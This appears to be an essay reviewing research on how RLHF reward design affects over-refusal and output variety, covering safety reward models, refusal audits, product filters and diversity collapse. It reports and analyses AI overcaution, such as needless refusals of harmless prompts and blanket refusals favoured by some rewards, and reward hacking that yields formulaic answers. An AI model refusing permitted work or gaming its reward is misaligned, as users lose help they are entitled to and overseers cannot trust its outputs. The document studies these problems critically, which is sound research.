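Early RLHF at Anthropic produced evasive assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained on both. Some policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) attributed the evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. Because that error was in the labels, reward models that differed only in random seed would probably all have learned it.

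Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was trained with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score alone for prompts tagged as potentially unsafe and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, and the other 11% were safe answers that would get no credit for helpfulness. Because the helpfulness score did not count on tagged prompts, a needless refusal there lowered the reward only if the safety model scored it lower.

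Meta also varied the amount of safety data while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. False refusals rose as the safety data grew to about 100,000 examples. They stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts but were far more common on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" (a sweet) recipe. Llama 2's high refusal rate on XSTest fits this pattern, but its system prompt may also have contributed.

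More recent work suggests that the wording of the training examples matters as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses to harmful requests that contained a refusal statement, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe questions that each fine-tuned model failed to answer.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Explanation only | Both |
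|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 29% | 61% |
| 512 | 68% | 25% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 29% | 64% |

With statements only, quadrupling the data reduced compliance with one set of harmful requests from 3% to 1% but raised false refusals by 24 percentage points. With explanations only, false refusals hardly changed, and compliance with harmful requests was at most 6%. A stock refusal seems easy to learn and overuse. The experiment used supervised examples, not reward scores, but a policy trained on rewards might learn a uniform refusal just as easily.

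*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaced the mixture of scores with a constraint. The policy maximizes a helpfulness reward while keeping its average score from a separate harm model (the "cost model") at or below zero. Over three rounds, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.1% to 2.5%. But a limit on the average lets very harmless answers compensate for harmful ones. If nine answers in ten have a harm score of −1, the tenth can score 9. If the nine become more guarded and score −2 each, the tenth can score 18. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also criticizes the cost model for reacting to trigger words instead of the meaning of an answer. This error would penalize harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

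OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) showed that a better way of scoring safety could greatly reduce over-refusal. A language model checked each answer against simple statements, such as whether it contained an apology or judgemental language. The training reward was a weighted sum of these checks plus the score from a helpfulness reward model. The resulting policy refused about 3% of harmless test prompts, compared with about 15% for a baseline trained on human safety labels, though the baseline produced slightly fewer unsafe answers. Both methods combined helpfulness and safety, so combining the two goals does not by itself cause frequent refusals.

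### A pessimistic limit on harm

The closest controlled test of pessimism in this setting is a variant of Safe RLHF. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, replaced the limit on average harm with a limit on an upper estimate:

average harm + K × standard deviation of harm ≤ τ

Here τ is the permitted level, and K grows with the desired confidence and shrinks with the number of samples. After training, the procedure uses separate prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on average harm, and returns no model if the bound is too high. The comparison with ordinary Safe RLHF used the same reward and cost models for both methods, so the constraint was the main difference.

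GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts. The policies that wrote the answers were based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The pessimistic version won 55% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30%. On harmlessness it won 46% and lost 29%. Greater caution about harm therefore didn't reduce helpfulness in this test, and may have increased it. However, the test didn't measure refusal rates, and it covered only one policy per method.

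The form of the constraint offers a possible explanation. For an answer with harm score C, it changes the reward by the following amount, apart from a constant:

−λ [C + K (C − μ)² / (2S)]

where μ and S are the average and standard deviation of the policy's harm scores, and λ is the strength of the constraint. The squared term penalizes answers that are unusually harmless as well as those that are unusually harmful. With K at 0.5, an answer more than two standard deviations below the average loses reward for being even less harmful. If blanket refusals have the lowest harm scores, the method discourages them.

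This pessimism differs from an ensemble's because the method takes the standard deviation across answers scored by a single cost model. The standard deviation therefore reflects the limited number of samples and how much their harm scores vary. The method can't detect when the cost model wrongly treats a harmless answer as harmful, and its guarantee covers harm only as the cost model measures it.

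Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues' later paper, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), aims to limit rare but severe harms by comparing the policy's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference policy. The method improved harmlessness over Safe RLHF while remaining competitive on helpfulness. However, the basic form of its constraint adds up the reductions in harm across the distribution and ignores increases. If the lowest 90% of harm scores each fell by 1 and the rest rose by 10, the constraint would record an improvement of 0.9, although average harm would have risen by 0.1. A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint by making harmless answers more guarded. The paper also proposes giving more weight to the highest harm scores, which reduces this incentive.

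### Rewarding safe help

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the new training objective OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. Earlier training taught models to comply fully with requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest. Safe-completion training instead bases the reward on the answer, multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining what the model can't provide and suggesting a safe alternative.

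Suppose a user asks for help with a chemical that has both ordinary and dangerous uses, and each response's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Detailed instructions that score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety earn 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, and safe general guidance that scores 0.5 and 1 earns 0.5, five times as much as the refusal. Averaging the two scores instead would rank the refusal above the detailed instructions by only 0.05.

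OpenAI reported that, in controlled experiments and comparisons of released models, this training improved safety, particularly on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and substantially increased helpfulness. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores still requires an accurate safety score. If a harmless full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.3 for safety, it earns 0.27. That is more than the bare refusal earns, but less than the 0.4 earned by a polite redirection that scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Training then favors the redirection, a softer form of over-refusal that a count of refusals may miss.

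### Competing rewards and a shared KL budget

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar argue that models that reason before answering often refuse because they avoid thinking through a possibly harmful request, and so miss its harmless reading. To fix this, they reward harmful content in the model's private reasoning and safety in its final answer. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and a refusal check by GPT-5 mini.

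In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A tenth of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, so some looked dangerous. The first version of the training gave each response to a harmful prompt a single reward, the sum of the two scores. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful.

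Kim and Kumar attribute the problem to a shared KL budget. One penalty keeps the policy near its starting point on both kinds of prompt, so the more the policy changes to make its reasoning more harmful, the less it can change to stay helpful elsewhere. They conclude that this imbalance made over-refusal worse. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the budget or give each kind of prompt its own. The same network also handles both kinds, so behavior learned on harmful prompts could spread to harmless ones even without a KL penalty. In addition, the measure that fell during training was the helpfulness reward, only half of which came from the refusal check.

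The second version skipped responses that already had the highest safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful instead of more, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together. The final version, SEAR, gives the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, each applied only to its own part of the text. Harmful reasoning increased without growing uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

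SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for training on answer safety without the competing reward and 0.910 for the version with a single summed reward. The measure is the quadratic mean of how often the model resisted attacks designed to extract harmful answers and how often it answered harmless prompts that looked harmful. The combined score doesn't show how much of SEAR's gain came from refusing fewer harmless prompts. If SEAR and the 0.892 model had both resisted 95% of attacks, SEAR would have refused about 9% of the harmless prompts and the other model about 17%. If both had answered the same share of harmless prompts, the whole gain would be in safety.

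The quadratic mean also favours uneven results. A model that resisted 99% of attacks and answered 80% of harmless prompts would score 0.900, more than one that achieved 89.5% on both. Refusing everything would score 0.707. Each method's final model was an average of the weights from four training runs, which makes the result more stable but leaves only one score per method and no measure of the variation between runs. The improvement is promising evidence that separating the rewards helps, but the combined score doesn't establish how many refusals the separation prevents.

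*SAVeR²* (2026) addresses harmless requests more directly. It adds harmless prompts on which the model earns reward for reasoning about safety, concluding that the request is acceptable and then answering it. One of the rewards depends on whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Training on these prompts explicitly rewards the policy for answering, which a penalty on ensemble disagreement does not do.

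### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas measured refusals in 21 open-weight models, most of them released before 2026. The table gives OR-Bench results for five of the models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
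| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures, while Airavata, a model for Hindi, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Frequent refusal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The near-zero correlation between the two rates is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because with 21 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, and the models differ in almost every respect. Making one model more cautious could still increase its refusals, as adding safety data did for Llama 2.

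Some of the refusals were clearly reactions to surface features. Llama 3 8B refused to answer a person who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behavior persisted within model families. On a test about demographic groups, Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%, while Qwen models' rates were consistently low. The researchers take this as a sign that training after pretraining matters more than architecture or size. But the difference in over-refusal between families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Models in the same family also share much of their pretraining data, so the audit can't show which training stage is responsible.

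### Refusals and filters in released models

The most recent models often have a very low trained refusal rate on harmless requests. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The 5.1 model, released in September, also rarely refused harmless requests. However, Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, so its over-refusal rate may be low partly because it is more permissive.

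Figures from other companies are hard to compare with these. In its system card for o1 (2024), OpenAI reported the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse, while Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gave only the change in unjustified refusals from the previous model. Each company also uses its own prompts and graders. Jordan's tests allow a better comparison because they used the same prompts for all three companies' models.

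Many of the blocks users encounter come from filters separate from the model. Comparing Claude Fable and Claude Mythos helps measure this effect because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the latest versions. Any systematic difference between them on the same test must come from the safeguards, not from training.

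The technology blogger paddo (2026) describes one such difference in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity filters interrupted unrelated tasks. Someone who saw only Fable's score might conclude that safety training had made the model less capable.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, which is an upper limit on the share with a mistaken block, since some triggers were justified. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. This deliberate conservatism reduces helpfulness, but it applies to a filter's threshold for blocking requests, not to an ensemble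 of reward models or the policy's training.

### What laboratories disclose about reward models

Laboratories seldom explain publicly how they combine their reward models. The September card describes extensive training after pretraining to align the model with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The card's summary of training doesn't mention how many reward models Anthropic used or how it combined their scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the corresponding part of the next card.

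OpenAI has been more specific in its research papers, which describe one method that adds rule-based rewards to a helpfulness score and another that multiplies helpfulness by safety. Both methods combine scores for different goals, rather than conservatively combining several estimates of the same score.

Google's technical report for Gemma 3 (2025), a family of open-weight models, has the clearest disclosure about combining reward models for the same purpose. It lists weight-averaged reward models among its sources of reward. This is the WARM approach, which is closer to the mean rule than to the minimum rule. The report doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging on refusals.

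Released models can't show whether ensemble pessimism causes refusals, because no laboratory has published a pair of models that differ only in whether training used a mean or a conservative rule. Even if a laboratory disclosed that it used the minimum rule, its model's refusal rate would also depend on the preference labels, the safety examples, the starting model and the system prompt. The low refusal rates of recent models aren't evidence that the rule is harmless, because there is no sign that those models were trained with it.

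## Blandness and loss of variety

A cautious policy can answer every request and still be less useful if its answers are all very similar. This would matter most in creative work and for users who ask for several answers to choose from.

### How a penalty on disagreement could narrow the answers

Reward models tend to give unusual answers differing scores, so a penalty on those differences favours typical answers, even if the unusual ones are just as good.

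Suppose an ensemble gives a familiar story plot and several original ones the same mean score, but the standard deviation of the scores is 0.1 for the familiar plot and 0.5 for each original one. A variance penalty with a weight of 1 subtracts 0.01 from the familiar plot's score and 0.25 from the others. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the familiar plot over the original ones by 11. If the starting model used the familiar plot 30% of the time, the trained policy uses it 83% of the time. Without the penalty, the share would stay at 30%.

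### How preventing hacks could restore variety

Reward hacking also makes answers more alike, because a trick that raises the reward spreads across the policy's answers. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its answers with a stock phrase that raises their reward by half a point more than it should. With β at 0.1, ordinary training raises that share to 60%. If the reward models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 for those answers and 0 for the rest, the variance penalty cancels nearly all of the extra half point, and the share stays near 1%. If the reward models all overrate the phrase by the same amount, the penalty has no effect.

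In practice, reward hacking often produces formulaic answers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' work, policies wrote half their answers as lists and dropped numbers from news summaries. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of hacked answers that open with a stock apology and refusal, and others that are far too long.

Research on image generators supports the link between reward hacking and loss of variety. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) describes reduced diversity as a common result of overoptimization. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared methods after optimizing the reward to the same degree. Images from two earlier methods converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while images from the paper's own method, designed to reduce overoptimization,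 were more varied. This comparison was based on looking at sample images rather than measuring variety.

Removing reward errors may not be enough to preserve variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that collapse onto a few images is an unavoidable result of maximizing expected reward, not a sign of a faulty reward. Even a perfect reward model scores one answer highest, and an unconstrained policy will give that answer every time.

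### Narrowing under ordinary preference training

Preference training reduces variety even without a penalty on disagreement between reward models, so an experiment has to separate the effect of caution from this baseline. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries with the same model after RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries varied much less in wording and meaning, but a test for contradictions between summaries found no meaningful difference between the models. Initial tests on instruction following found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

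In that experiment, variety fell when Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 1, and the summaries generally got worse. In theory, a heavier penalty should preserve variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a lighter penalty lets high-scoring answers take more of the probability, and the exact solution of the penalized problem approaches the starting model as the penalty grows. The result therefore probably reflects how training went. Even so, it shows that a policy held close to its starting point may not keep its variety.

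*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 16 sampled answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change in semantic spread at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's spread.

| Version | Training on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Spread retained |
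|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. The Think model learned from examples written by only two other models, which probably explains the early loss, and DPO then had little variety left to remove. A conservative reward might likewise have little effect on variety if the policy's outputs are already narrow.

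For stories, the average number of effectively distinct outputs in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct models. A model judge still preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety but won only about half of their comparisons, so retained variety can mean that training changed little. Measuring only wording would have hidden the collapse, because the Think model's lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

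Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the finding that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. A fair test of conservative ensembles therefore has to measure variety among good answers.

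### How strong the evidence of sameness is

A prominent claim about sameness across models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found one dominant image and many rare ones, with 80.5% of the answers using a river and 13.6% a weaver. In responses from 43 models, shared by the original team, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% a weaver. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

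Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the original baseline, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because two answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble each other somewhat. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the similarity threshold of 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of it is specific to language models.

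The loss of variety is severe in some settings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more varied than the target they should match on some datasets.

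### Raters' preference for typical text

Part of the narrowing comes from the preference labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. They model the learned reward as

true quality + α log π₀(y | x)

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that a pretrained model gives the answer, a stand-in for how typical it is. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and tested whether the more typical answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. With two different pretrained models as the measure of typicality, α came out at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07.

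If π₀ is also the starting model, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

An exponent above 1 makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the first joke's share rises to 94%. The size of this effect is only illustrative, because the estimates of α used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

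Reward models trained on the same labels would all learn this bias, so their disagreement would not reveal it. A variance penalty could strengthen the bias. Suppose the variance of the ensemble's scores equals −c log π₀(y | x), so that it grows as answers become less likely. A penalty with weight λ then adds λc to α, and the exponent becomes 1 + (α + λc)/β. In the example, a λc of 0.1 would raise the first joke's share from 94% to 96%. The increase is small because the bias in the labels has already removed most of the variety.

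Typical writing isn't necessarily better writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) scored passages with a reward model trained on experts' preferences. Among passages written by language models, higher uncertainty went with slightly higher quality, with an average correlation of 0.11. (The uncertainty here concerns the text, not the reward.)

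Users can recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities, which increased semantic variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. People who compared pairs of jokes rated their difference at 3.01 on a four-point scale, up from 1.83. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off the model's reasoning, not asking for several answers.

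### Whether caution adds to the loss

No published experiment appears to vary the penalty on ensemble disagreement and measure variety, creativity or specificity. The closest is the summarization experiment in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, where the penalty may have discouraged unfamiliar answers or just prevented reward hacking. Yu and colleagues penalized atypical answers when choosing among samples. This penalty targets unusual text directly, but they tested its effect on accuracy.

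The two mechanisms imply different results at different stages of training. Early on, when there is little hacking to prevent, a penalty should reduce variety relative to the mean rule. Later, it should increase variety if the ensemble's members disagree about the hacks that have spread. An experiment could test this by training policies from the same starting model with several penalty weights and comparing the variety of their good answers at equal KL divergence.

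A test without policy training would take less compute. Researchers could score many answers of similar quality with an existing ensemble and check whether the variance among its members' scores rises as the answers become less likely. If it doesn't, the argument that conservative ensembles make answers blander loses its main premise.

### Uncertainty as a reason for variety

Uncertainty about the reward can also be a reason to vary the answers. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). Training draws n answers from the policy and a reward function R from a distribution of plausible ones, and the policy earns the score of the best answer in the set. The main version maximizes

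E over R and y₁, …, y_n of max(R(y₁), …, R(y_n))

Suppose half of users like puns and half like comic stories, and the prompt doesn't reveal which kind is asking. One reward function gives puns a score of 1 and stories 0, and the other does the reverse. Both give a bland joke 0.4. The table shows how three policies score.

| Policy | Mean rule | Minimum rule | ROSA, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
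| Always a pun | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half puns, half stories | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always the bland joke | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mean rule scores the first two policies equally, and the minimum rule selects the bland joke. ROSA favours the mixture because two draws from it have a three-in-four chance of including the kind of joke the user likes.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if each reward function gives 1 to its own single best answer and 0 to all others, and all the functions are equally likely, the optimal policy gives each of those best answers equally often for any n of at least 2. Under their formula, if two functions have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the policy gives the corresponding answers 80% and 20% of the time when n is 2, and about 55% and 45% of the time when n is 8.

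One experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted only correct answers within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. But some of the length was padding. The paper's long sample answer, which spends more than 4,000 characters on a one-line sum, repeats the same steps and praises the usefulness of complex numbers.

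Another experiment compared ROSA with ordinary training and two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. Eight judges each rewarded answers that matched their own target, and six, three or one of the eight had the correct target. ROSA was the most robust, as measured by the chance that at least one of k answers was correct.

This result is weak evidence about caution with ordinary reward models, because the set-up made the cautious rules almost useless. With even one wrong judge, a correct answer has a minimum score of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the policy can't learn from the minimum rule. The other rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. With three correct judges, a correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores about −0.11, lower than the 0 for an answer that no judge accepts. The measure of success also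 resembles ROSA's own objective because it counts the best of several answers, while many users see only one.

ROSA and the penalty on disagreement suit different kinds of uncertainty. When reward models disagree because people's tastes differ, as the Llama-based and Gemma-based models did over freedom and love, varied answers serve more people, and the penalty would discard them. When reward models disagree because one of them is wrong, variety can be harmful. For example, if four of five reward models give 1 only to a good answer and the fifth gives 1 only to a hack, the optimal ROSA policy with two answers per set produces the hack 20% of the time, while a policy that maximizes the mean score never does.
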